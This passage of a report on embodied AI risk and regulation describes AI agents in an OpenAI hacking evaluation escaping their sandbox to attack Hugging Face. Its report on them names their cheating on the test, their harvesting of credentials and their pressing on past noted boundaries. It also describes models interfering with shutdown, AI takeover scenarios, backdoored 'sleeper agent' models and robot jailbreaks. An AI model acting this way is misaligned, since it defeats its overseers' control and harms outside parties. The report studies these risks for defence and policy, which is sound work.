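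Parada introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026 to test the further skills a robot needs when it works with a VLA. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it checks whether a model refuses tasks that break operating limits, triggers a stop after a fault or when someone comes too close, withholds tasks the VLA probably can't do, and asks a person when instructions are unclear. The launch posts gave no scores for it.

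They did give scores for two other safety tests, and eesel copied those scores. On following safety instructions, ER 2 scored 97.9% and its predecessor, ER 1.6, scored 47.2%. Two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 95.9% and 91.4%. Google DeepMind had released ER 1.6 as a robotics model in April, so a buyer who chose it for its specialisation would have got the lowest-scoring of these four models on this test.

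Scores like these are limited evidence when they come from the developer. Google DeepMind chose the tasks and generated the ASIMOV-2.0 scenes with its own Gemini, Imagen and Veo models, which may suit Gemini models better than others. Human raters supplied the answers, which reduces that risk, but the team dropped items on which the raters disagreed, and such cases are common in a real kitchen. Training on examples generated the same way also improves scores. After only 200 of them, a Gemini robotics model broke fewer limits than any rival. It may have learned to reason about limits in general, or mainly to handle this kind of question.

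Google DeepMind has published the tests, so outsiders can at least rerun them, but even an independent result would describe only the model. *ARC* (2026), a paper on governing deployed robots, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic does not certify a whole system or determine what a particular robot is allowed to do at a particular site. A score can go into a safety case as one piece of evidence, alongside measured stopping distances.

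### Keeping intruders out

The six layers protect against accidents, but an intruder may be able to switch some of them off. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies and finds that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) concludes from more than 500 papers that attackers can lead robots into unsafe actions by tampering with their sensor input, instructions or training data. In some tests, language models running a robot have interfered with attempts to shut it down. The emergency stop should therefore work without passing through the model, and the model should be unable to change it.

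Signed updates prevent strangers from installing software. The maker uses a secret key to compute a code, called a signature, from each update. The robot checks the signature with a matching public key and rejects the update if even one character has changed. This protection fails if somebody steals the secret key, so makers should keep it on a machine without an internet connection and require two people to use it. A genuine update can still be faulty, because the signature proves only where it came from.

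Separating the networks limits how far an intruder can get. The cameras, the AI and the maintenance connection need some contact with the outside world, but the safety controller needs almost none. In the Siemens cell, stop commands travel over ordinary Wi-Fi equipment as numbered messages with time limits and checksums, which reveal lost, late or damaged data. These checks are designed to catch accidental faults, and an intruder who can write complete messages may be able to forge valid ones. The wireless network therefore also needs encryption and a barrier between it and the office network.

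Operator authentication limits who can give a machine orders. Anyone in the room should be able to stop a robot without a password, but restarting it, driving it remotely or raising its speed limit should require a personal login. This is especially important for home robots that people help operate remotely, because a stranger who stole an operator's password could look around a bedroom and move the robot's hands.

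Engineers can use logs to find out which layer failed. A useful log records what the sensors detected, what the AI commanded, whether the safety controller intervened, which software version was running and who was logged in. If a robot hits a shelf at 1.5 metres per second when its limit was 1, the log should show whether the controller failed or somebody had changed the limit. All the devices' clocks have to agree, and a copy of the log has to be stored where neither the AI nor an intruder can edit it.

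The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes cybersecurity requirements. In February 2026 the certifier SGS confirmed that a series of robot arms from the Chinese maker DOBOT met them, after checks that included access control, communications, open ports and software updates. SGS also helped DOBOT find weaknesses and improve the design. This probably made the arms safer, but it means that SGS was partly judging its own advice.

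### One fault in every machine

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update was genuine, so no signature check would have stopped it. A similar mistake in the balance software of humanoid robots could make thousands of them fall over on the same morning.

Makers can reduce the danger by updating a few machines first. Suppose a company has 10,000 robots, and a new version causes one dangerous fault per 1,000 robot-hours (both figures are invented). If every robot gets the update at once and the company needs six hours to notice and react, it can expect 60 faults. If it first updates 100 robots for a day, it can expect 2.4 faults and has a 91% chance of seeing at least one before it updates the other 9,900.

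Updating a small group of robots first works less well for rare faults. If the new version causes one fault per 100,000 robot-hours, the first 100 robots have only a 2% chance of revealing it in a day. Once the full fleet was updated, it would have more than two faults a day. The company also needs to be able to restore the previous version quickly, and it should have practised doing so.

An intrusion can spread faster than a bad update, because the attacker has no reason to go slowly. In September 2025 security researchers disclosed a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the G1, that could have let one compromised robot infect others nearby. Giving each robot its own keys limits the spread, because the keys from one robot don't work on the others.

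The fleet-wide stop is itself an attractive target, because an attacker who controlled it could halt every truck on a busy freight route or every robot in a factory. If it runs on the same servers as the updates, an intruder who sends out bad software may also be able to block the order to stop. Operators should keep the two systems separate, with different keys and staff. They should also hold regular drills in which they suspend part of the fleet, count how many machines reach a safe state, and measure how long the slowest one takes.

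## Judging whether robot bodies raise the risk of catastrophe

In the debate about AI, "catastrophe" usually means something people could not recover from, such as the death of most of humanity or humanity's permanent loss of the power to govern itself. A bad update that made thousands of humanoid robots fall over on the same morning would not qualify, because people would repair them.

In *Embodied AI: Emerging Risks and Opportunities for Policy Action*, Perlo, Robey, Barez and colleagues (2025) sort the risks of AI in physical machines into four groups. Physical risks include accidents and attacks, for example by someone who tricks a robot's language model into ignoring its safety rules. Informational risks include spying through a robot's cameras. The economic risks are job losses, inequality and the concentration of power, and the social risks range from discrimination to unhealthy attachment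 to machines. Perlo and colleagues also reviewed American, British and European policy and found a serious lack of rules for all three economic risks, whether the cause was a conventional robot, a driverless vehicle or a software agent.

Sorting risks by type of harm helps a government decide which regulator should handle each. It is less useful for judging catastrophe, because one type can cover outcomes of very different severity. Job losses, for example, could mean a hard decade for some regions or the start of people's permanent exclusion from power. The list also has no separate entry for loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions. Writers on catastrophic risk worry about loss of control, a small group seizing power with obedient machines, people slowly losing influence because nobody needs their work, and fast weapons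 setting off an accidental war.

### AI that no longer needs people

The argument that robots make a loss of control more dangerous has four premises:

1. Developers build smarter-than-human AI.
2. Some of it has aims that conflict with theirs, and they fail to notice or correct this.
3. It gains enough power that people can't switch it off.
4. It can keep its chips, power stations and factories running without people's cooperation.

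AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, has two endings. In one, an American company's AI secretly has aims of its own by late 2027. It could perhaps stage a coup then, but people might still shut it down, so it makes itself useful to the government. In 2028 it plans new industrial zones and directs the workers through phones and smart glasses. By the end of that year the zones produce a million robots a month. In 2030, when it no longer needs people, the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

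In the story, the last realistic chance for humans to keep control comes at the end of 2027, before the robot boom begins. Robots in this version allow the AI to do without the people it has already outmanoeuvred, but they don't cause the loss of control.

A million robots a month is about 20 times the rate at which factories installed industrial robots in 2025. If all of them were humanoids, production would have to grow 240-fold from IDC's count for the first half of 2026, doubling every four months until the end of 2028. IDC's growth figures imply that shipments have been doubling about every five months, which makes the required pace more plausible. But most of the humanoids shipped went to laboratories, training centres and shows, and few could build anything.

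Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous destructive power while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. He argued that if AI can design a plague, other AI systems should be able to help detect and treat it. His objection weakens the third premise most if many groups have good AI, and least if one system is far ahead of the rest.

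Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee have debated the fourth premise in more detail. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. That would require robots to mine quartz, make chips, build power stations and repair one another. She thought self-sufficiency was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate was 50 years (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*).

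Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks the limit is more likely to be the AI than the hardware, in which case better AI would make existing machines far more useful. Lee points to durability and the cost of repair. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots that worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere, but they still haven't. He also doubts that AI could learn everything chip workers know. If those workers all vanished but left their machines and textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on that work because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

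The factory evidence so far supports Lee on durability. ZhaoFeng's loading robots had averaged about 67 working hours each, and Tesla was still struggling with robot hands that broke. But Lee bases his long timeline on how slowly human engineers have improved robots, so it would be a poor guide if smarter-than-human AI took over the engineering, as Cotra's forecast assumes.

Self-sufficiency is also a matter of degree. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. She would worry much more if the number fell to a few thousand, because an AI might bribe or threaten that many. Lee expects the number to stay far higher because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. For example, a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of its work still needs someone in Chile.

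### Could an AI take over without robots?

An AI might not need robots to take over, because it could persuade officials, break into computer systems or pay people to act for it. A marketplace called RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let software agents hire people for physical tasks. Hundreds of thousands of people soon signed up, according to Becher's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (2026). A reporter earned nothing in two days on the site, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), so the site is little evidence of what AI can get done. But companies hire contractors by email every day, and an AI with money could do the same.

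Robot bodies matter more to how long such a takeover could last. Hired workers can talk to each other, go on strike or cut a cable once they realise they are working for an AI. Cotra accepts that AI systems might keep control while depending on people for physical work. But AI systems that depend on people could not kill everyone without also destroying themselves. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* makes this point about the electricity grid, which people run.

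Researchers at RAND reached a similar conclusion when they studied whether AI could cause human extinction. According to The Sociable, they thought an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, access to key physical systems, the ability to survive without human maintainers, and the ability to deceive people. A RAND scientist argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction would not be easy to bring about even with all four. Capable robots would let an AI survive without human maintainers, which no AI can do today.

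An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an AI gains control of vital infrastructure. Assume people win back control in 80% of cases if the AI still depends on them, but in only 20% if it has capable robots.

lasting takeover without robots = 2% × 20% = 0.4%

lasting takeover with robots = 2% × 80% = 1.6%

In this example, robots make a lasting takeover four times as likely without changing the 2% chance of an initial takeover. They might also raise that 2%, because an AI that depends less on people has less reason to wait before acting against them, and a shorter wait gives people less time to discover its aims. Halving the 2% through better training or monitoring would halve both results.

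### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 provided real evidence for the premise that AI systems will act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which each software agent had to break into a program and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they left one another messages on a shared server and used it to reach the internet. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

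Three researchers, including Cotra, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Two were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. The investigators took no payment, but they had to use AI agents that were often unreliable to read most of the transcripts, and OpenAI could redact their report.

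The agents attacked Hugging Face only to do better on a test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents stuck on such tasks soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes by cheating. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they looked there for clues about the scoring. OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores.

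Several agents noted that the attack was probably outside their task but carried on. One held back, and another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some stopped working on their own tasks to gather passwords and access that might help the group.

People missed several chances to intervene. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, nine days after it began.

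The incident is strong evidence that general agents can pursue a goal nobody gave them, pool their abilities and get past barriers their developers trusted. It is weaker evidence that they want power, because they were mostly trying to pass a test, and OpenAI had told them to hack and had reduced their safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the activity as unsafe, but this is the company's claim about its own guardrails. OpenAI could end the test runs because they were on computers it controlled, but an AI that ran its own power stations would be much harder to stop.

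None of this shows that a robot would behave the same way. Most robots still repeat programmed movements, and the learned policies that control some newer ones are much narrower than the models behind OpenAI's agents. A policy that loads bearings can injure someone by dropping one, but it can't write a hacking program or recruit 700 others. The gap is narrowing where developers use general models to plan a robot's work or, as with Google's Gemini 4 models, to write its control programs.

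A hostile agent could also take control of robots from outside. RAND warns that millions of robots may one day be only "a software update away" from serving an AI-enabled adversary, although it expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings. In July OpenAI's agents obtained a signing key from the shared server and used it to forge administrator credentials. A robot maker that kept its update key on a similar server would be exposed to the same kind of theft, even if its robots' own policy was harmless.

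### Seizing power with machines that obey

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Lawmakers voted it down within hours. The Constitutional Court later said they were able to do so because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Robots given the same orders would not hold back in this way unless someone designed them to.

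Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) generalise the point in *AI-enabled coups*. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. AI that surpasses the best human experts at planning, hacking and weapons design could remove that need. A leader might replace officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. A developer might build a secret loyalty into systems that an army later buys, or a few insiders might keep the most capable AI to themselves. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects, and that even established democracies are at risk.

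The argument holds only if the machines obey the plotters, are good enough at the job, and face no equal force. The first condition is easy to accept, because armies require their equipment to obey. Whether the second is met depends on the machine. A humanoid that fails at nearly half its chores in unfamiliar homes can't police a city, but armed drones already work, and software is taking over more of their flying.

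Coup plotters would need fewer machines than a self-sufficient AI would. They would not have to replace a whole army if they could seize the capital while most units waited to see who won. Assuming 5,000 machines were enough, that would equal about five weeks of the world's humanoid shipments in early 2026. The plotters would also not need robots for mining or chipmaking, because people could still do that work. Workers could strike, as they have against past coups, but that threat would weaken as robots took over their jobs.

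Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable AI with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee its developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Using several suppliers would limit the damage from a secret loyalty in one supplier's AI, but it would do much less to restrain a president who lawfully commands every supplier's machines.

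Audits may also miss a well-hidden loyalty. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could test such a model for weeks without seeing anything wrong.

The most direct safeguard would be to train military AI to refuse plainly illegal orders, as soldiers must. Armed forces have a serious objection that a model able to refuse orders may do so during a lawful operation, which the Pentagon raised in its dispute with Anthropic. One answer is to let the machine refuse only a short list of acts, such as using force against a legislature, and to require a second authority outside the chain of command to override a refusal. The software would still need protection from plotters trying to replace it.

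A coup by people could also turn into a loss of control. A reader replying to *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that plotters would have to trust their AI with power and would have few people left to check it. In the second ending of AI 2027, the AI instead does what it is told. A small committee of company leaders and officials gains power over everyone and mostly uses it well, though nobody outside the committee could have made it do so.

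### Losing influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without anyone plotting to take it. Governments look after citizens partly because they need taxes, labour and military service from them, and companies need workers and customers. As AI takes over that work, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. A company that refuses on principle to replace its staff with AI may lose out to one that does. Even if each decision is voluntary and sensible, the result can be a society in which most people have no leverage.

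If AI took over office work, physical work would be people's remaining source of bargaining power, and robots could weaken it. Perlo and colleagues expect embodied AI to make employers less dependent on workers and less responsive to them.

The weakest premise is that influence depends on being useful. Pensioners don't work, yet they hold savings, vote in large numbers and win generous policies. Norway has remained a democracy even though its large oil revenues reduce the state's need for income taxes. Strong institutions can evidently outlast the conditions that produced them. But no country has yet reached the point where hardly anyone is needed. Norway still needs its people to run its hospitals and army, and pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old.

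Another reply is that people could ask a trustworthy AI to warn them and help them keep their influence. This would work for problems that one owner can solve alone, but less well when competition is what causes people to lose influence, because an AI that loyally serves one company will probably advise it to automate before its rivals do.

Lee expects fixed and specialised machines to do 95% to 99% of a job and people to do the rest. This is reassuring in a different way, because the remaining workers could still halt production. But a factory that once employed 1,000 people might keep only ten, and an owner can replace or pay off ten people much more easily than a thousand.

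Humanoids have so far taken too few jobs to change anyone's political influence, so there is still time to act. But a gradual loss of influence has no obvious deadline. Unlike a military coup, the point at which a government stops needing its voters may pass without them noticing.

### Accidents and wars at machine speed

Accidents and unintended wars can happen without smarter-than-human AI or machines with aims of their own. An accident alone is unlikely to be a catastrophe in the sense used here. Suppose a fault disabled the brakes of 10 million driverless cars at once, a tenth of them were moving, and one in a hundred of those killed one person. The 10,000 deaths would be a disaster, but people would take the cars off the road and recover.

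A war between nuclear powers could be much worse. For machines to start one by mistake, both sides would have to let them return fire without waiting for a person, one side's machines would have to misread something, and the fighting would have to escalate before leaders could stop it. If each side's systems answered an attack within 20 seconds, and leaders needed 15 minutes to assemble and understand what had happened, the machines could exchange 45 strikes in that time.

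Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down sharply within minutes. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market was enough for prices there to start recovering. Exchanges could also cancel some of the worst trades afterwards, which is not possible with a missile strike.

Having time to doubt a warning has probably prevented disasters before. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm because he judged that a real attack would be larger, whereas a program with a fixed rule for responding to five missiles would have applied it.

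The link from robots to nuclear war is still indirect. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But conventional drones could destroy a warning radar or a submarine, and leaders might then think a nuclear attack was coming. The evidence that fast machines would escalate a crisis comes mostly from war games and analogies. Even so, the danger could arise with machines much like those armed forces are testing now, so it doesn't depend on the long-range forecasts Cotra and Lee disagree about.

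### What slows the machines down

A company can copy software in minutes, but every robot needs motors, magnets, a battery and somebody to assemble it. Slow growth in the number of robots gives people time to respond to a loss of control or a gradual loss of influence. It protects them less against a coup, which might need only a few thousand machines, and little against an intruder who takes over robots that people have already bought.

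Large numbers of robots are hard to hide. Inspectors could count factories, and suppliers would notice an order for millions of actuators. But in the AI 2027 scenario, the government approves the factories, investors profit from them and nobody has a reason to object. Inspectors also can't tell whose instructions robots will follow by counting them.

Short battery life limits a robot rebellion more than it limits a government that uses robots. Unitree's G1 runs for about two hours on a charge, so cutting the electricity would stop a hijacked fleet of them the same day. A government or an AI that controlled the power stations could keep its robots charged.

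Robots' need for repair is probably the strongest protection against an AI that tries to do without people. If we assume robots last two years, the AI would need enough factories and mines to replace half of them every year just to keep the number steady. Human plotters have an easier task because they only need enough technicians who will help them, whether out of loyalty, out of fear or for money.

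Robots therefore add most to the danger of a lasting AI takeover, but only once they are far more durable and self-reliant than they are now. They could help a small group seize power well before then.

### Signs to watch

The most informative measurement would be the number of people needed to keep AI running. Cotra guesses that it is tens of millions. She would like researchers to map the whole supply chain, from quartz mines to data centres, and record which steps people still perform.

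She also proposes a test for any industry. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she calls machines "adequate" when they can produce something with no people involved, however slowly. By her account, no major sector has reached that point; if people stopped farming tomorrow, the tractors would stand still. The first mine or power station to run for a year without anyone repairing or supplying it would be a much more important sign than a record number of robots.

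| What to watch | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| People needed to sustain AI | A measured fall towards thousands | Still millions as robot use spreads |
| Repair | Robots that repair robots for months without help | Hands and joints that keep failing after a few thousand hours |
| Software agents | Unauthorised actions with full safeguards switched on | Outside investigators find few, using tests at least as hard |
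| Control of armed machines | One supplier, or one office that can change every machine's software | Several suppliers, and a second authority for major changes |
| Political influence | Governments that fund themselves from automated industry and ignore strikes | Wide ownership of robots, and voters who still win disputes |
| Military rules | Permission to return fire when communications fail | Tested hotlines, and pauses that both sides respect |

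Some of these signs could appear together, with one suggesting lower risk and another higher risk. A country might buy its robots from five suppliers, which would make a coup by any one of them harder, while its mines and power stations became able to run without people. Lee says a rapid rise in the number of cheap, reliable humanoids would persuade him that he was wrong, even if their hands were poor, because people could redesign machines to have bigger knobs. Cotra would move her forecast to a later date if general-purpose robots made no progress over the next couple of years.

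## Setting rules for the companies and states that are racing

Safety rules take years to write, so a government has to start before the first mine runs without people. It has to decide which machines to cover, who tests them, what manufacturers must report and who pays when somebody gets hurt. This is harder when a software update can change what a machine does overnight, and when companies or countries that ignore the rules may pull ahead.

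### Which machines to cover

Perlo and colleagues recommend stricter certification for machines that are more capable or work in more sensitive places. A single rule for every AI robot would treat a children's toy and a driverless limousine alike. Weight, speed and contact with the public would be sensible first criteria, because an inspector can check them without understanding the software.

Current law mostly sorts machines by type of product. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, excludes road vehicles, aircraft, weapons and machines built for the armed forces or police. It also excludes household appliances covered by electrical or radio-equipment law, such as robot vacuum cleaners. It is less clear whether that exclusion covers a 60-kilogram humanoid that folds laundry at home and could also stack shelves in a shop.

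| Law | What it offers | What it misses in a robot that changes by update |
|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Safety assessment before sale; records of software versions | Updates the maker planned may need no new assessment |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk AI | Risk management, logging and human oversight | Duties for AI in products start only in August 2028 |
| EU product liability | Compensation without proof of negligence, including for faulty updates | Works only after somebody is hurt |
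| US workplace law | Employers must remove recognised serious hazards | No federal standard specific to robots |
| US consumer law | Makers must report dangerous defects; recalls | No general approval before sale |
| China's humanoid standards | A draft plan for at least 100 by 2028 | Makers can ignore a standard unless a law makes it mandatory |

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even where the act covers a robot, the Machinery Regulation will therefore apply without those duties for more than 18 months.

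### When an update needs a new test

The Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess only certain categories of machine, including those that use machine learning for a safety function such as detecting people. Makers can assess many other machines themselves. A humanoid with a conventional safety controller might therefore avoid outside assessment, even if a learned policy chooses all its movements. But the rule also gives makers a reason to keep the safety controller separate from the AI, which is good engineering.

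Under the regulation, which Perlo and colleagues quote, a machine must not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". This rule suits a welding arm, but the maker of a general-purpose robot would have to define its task in advance, even though the robot's selling point is that its owner can give it new tasks.

Updates make this harder. A change to a machine requires a new assessment only if it is a "substantial modification", meaning that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and that it creates or increases a danger that calls for certain new protective measures. A manufacturer that always intended to add chores by update can argue that it planned them. A clearer rule would require a new test whenever an update raises a limit on speed or force, changes the software that controls balance or detects people, or adds a task that involves heat, blades or lifting a person.

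Frequent retesting is practical for common failures. Showing that a robot's failure rate on a task is below 1% takes 300 trials without a failure, or 25 hours at five minutes per trial. If an update affects 20 hazardous tasks, retesting takes 500 robot-hours, which 50 robots can complete in ten hours. But a 1% rate of scalding people would be intolerable. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 25,000 robot-hours per task, so for rare injuries a regulator has to rely on evidence about the safety controller and reports from robots in use.

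Perlo and colleagues found few good tests for AI in physical machines and no laws that required them. Researchers have since partly filled the need for tests with ones such as ASIMOV-Agentic, but the places Perlo and colleagues studied still have no laws requiring them. Perlo and colleagues also doubt that laboratories used to checking locks and materials could judge a robot's learned control policy. Their proposed certificate would include a "model card" stating how the developer trained the robot, how it scored on safety tests and where it is meant to work. A regulator could then forbid using the robot anywhere else.

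### What makers must report

American employers must report a worker's death within eight hours and a hospital admission within 24. Makers of consumer products have 24 hours to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a defect that could create a substantial hazard. EU rules in force since December 2024 require makers to notify the authorities of serious accidents with consumer products.

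These duties produce counts of injuries, but a regulator needs rates. Ten injuries in 100,000 robot-hours would be alarming, while ten in 100 million might be a better record than people have doing the same work. Makers should therefore also report total operating hours, the software version involved and how often a person had to step in.

Investigators need records from the robot too. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires makers to keep data on safety decisions for a year, and the AI Act requires at least six months. Perlo and colleagues call these rules contradictory, but a maker can satisfy both by keeping the data for a year. They also raise the harder problem that a recorder in a home robot stores pictures of the home. Recording continuously but saving only the minutes before a collision, fall or emergency stop would limit the intrusion.

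### A home robot injures a visitor

Suppose a company outside the EU sells a humanoid to a family in Munich in March 2027. In June the company sends an update that lets the robot carry pans from the stove and raises its top arm speed from 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second. In July the robot turns round with a full pan, hits a visitor who has stepped behind it and scalds her. Her losses come to €30,000.

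| Party | Duty | Liability to the visitor |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Assess the planned update, keep records, report the accident | Liable if the robot was defective, even if the maker was careful |
| EU importer | Check that the maker carried out the required assessment | Also liable, because the maker is outside the EU |
| Supplier of the AI model | Depends on its contract and on the AI Act | Shares liability if its software was a defective component |
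| Owner | Follow the instructions and take reasonable care | Liable if at fault, for example for covering the robot's cameras |

The EU's revised product liability rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product and keep the maker responsible for updates under its control. A visitor burned by a robot can claim compensation even if she didn't buy it. She has to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her burn, which would be hard without the robot's records. If her case is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose those records. If the maker refuses, the court presumes the robot was defective.

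If the family had bought the robot in November 2026, the older rules would apply. The maker could then argue that the defect didn't exist when it sold the robot. A French court might also hold the owner liable even if the owner did nothing wrong, because French law makes people responsible for things in their keeping.

In the United States, the visitor would sue under state law. She could claim that the owner was negligent and that the robot's design was defective or its warnings inadequate, but courts are still working out when software counts as a product. If the robot scalded an employee at work, workers' compensation would usually cover the injury and bar a lawsuit against the employer, but not against the maker.

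Perlo and colleagues ask who should be responsible for a robot when one company made the body and another supplied a newer AI model. The revised EU rules offer a workable answer. An injured person can claim from either company if that company's part was defective, and the companies can argue afterwards about how to split the cost. Britain takes another approach to driverless cars, which Perlo and colleagues would extend to robots. A company is named in advance as responsible for the machine whenever it acts on its own.

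Liability also gives makers a reason to test, if enough victims are compensated. Suppose the update went to 10,000 robots, each working 1,000 hours a year, and raised serious injuries from one to five per million hours. That is 40 more injuries a year. At €100,000 per injury, the maker would owe €4 million, so it would have good reason to spend €1 million on a test that would have caught the problem. If only one victim in five were compensated, it would owe €800,000 and save money by skipping the test.

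### The American ban on new foreign robots

In July 2026 the United States introduced a rule based on where a robot is made. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has to authorise most electronic devices before companies can sell them, because they emit radio waves. On 28 July the FCC (2026) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security, so new models of these devices can't receive authorisation. A group of government agencies convened by the White House had judged the risk unacceptable and sent the FCC its determination the day before. A 2019 law on communications networks then required the FCC to act.

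The FCC rule covers robots that move on the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), sense their surroundings, connect to a network and work at a distance from an operator, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). These include humanoids, robot dogs, warehouse carts, and robotic vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers. Fixed arms, road vehicles and medical robots are exempt, and drones were already on the list.

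The rule doesn't name China, and it can apply to American companies' robots too. A robot counts as foreign unless it meets the government's "Buy American" standard, which requires US assembly and at least 65% domestic parts by cost, rising to 75% in 2029, according to Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out*.

The government's reasons were that foreign suppliers could cut off supplies to the country, and that foreign robots could spy on Americans or let someone else take control of them. The Decoder's *FCC bans new Chinese robots and power inverters* lists the incidents cited in the determination, including a flaw that gave outsiders access to cameras, microphones and floor plans from thousands of homes, and an apparent backdoor in Chinese robot dogs.

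The spying risk is real, but the rule addresses it only indirectly, because it restricts robots by where they come from and not by how well they resist intruders. An American robot with the same flaw could still go on sale. According to an FCC fact sheet, shops can keep selling models the agency has already authorised, owners can keep using theirs, and the rule doesn't affect purchases by the federal government. Makers may send older models certain software updates until at least January 2029. Those updates are one of the routes the government is worried about, but blocking security fixes would probably have been worse.

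The supply argument is stronger, since China has already used its rare-earth magnets as leverage. But dependence on Chinese parts is also why the rule hurts American developers. Suppose a robot contains $20,000 of parts, $9,000 of them Chinese, and American equivalents cost twice as much. The maker could reach 65% American content by replacing about $1,500 of the Chinese parts, which would raise its parts bill by 7%. Reaching 75% would raise the bill by 16%. Most companies could survive that, but founders told reporters that some motors, sensors and actuators aren't available from American suppliers at all. Employees have reportedly flown in from China with parts in their luggage.

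American makers disagree about whether the protection is worth it. Agility Robotics, which makes the Digit humanoid, welcomes the rule as a defence against cheaper Chinese rivals. Andrew Kang, who runs a robot-investment company, called its limits "almost impossible to solve for in the short term" in Semafor's *FCC ban on new Chinese robots poses challenges for US firms*. Chinese humanoids in the United States have so far gone almost entirely to research and entertainment, so losing them would affect laboratories before factories. Laboratories can still import some unauthorised robots for research, but the FCC has proposed cutting the limit from 4,000 units to 40.

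*Washington's robot curbs could slash the U.S.'s humanoid robotics revenue by 58%* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that IDC expects American revenue from humanoids in 2030 to be 58% lower than without the rule. The same forecast lowers annual growth from 13% to 9%. Over four years, that slowdown would reduce revenue by only about 13%, so the growth figures presumably describe a wider market. IDC expects household cleaning robots to lose just 18%, because their makers have many authorised models in stock and replace them less often than humanoid makers do.

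Exemptions could reduce the effect. The Department of Defense, now called the Department of War by the government, can approve a foreign robot if its maker submits a plan to move production to the United States. By late October the approved products included a floor cleaner and a South Korean company's warehouse vehicles, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). A company can lose its approval if it doesn't follow the plan, according to the National Law Review's *FCC Exempts Drones, Robots and Inverters*. On 28 October, Trump also ordered trade negotiations over robots and kept tariffs as an option, according to Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026).

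China's commerce ministry called the rule discrimination "under the banner of 'non-discrimination'" and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China will take resolute countermeasures if US insists on robot, inverter bans*. In August China tightened export controls on drones and technology bound for the United States and imposed sanctions on an American testing firm. The Standard's *US communications agency is the unlikely spearhead of Trump's China policy* describes this as a response to the FCC's measures and other American trade actions. The FCC has since voted to stop accepting tests from laboratories in China starting in December 2028, and the ministry has threatened to retaliate again (Global Times' *China urges US to immediately revoke FCC restrictions on Chinese testing labs*).

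### Why rivals cut corners

A small table with invented points shows why a company might release a robot too early even if it would prefer everyone to be careful.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival ships early |
|---|---|---|
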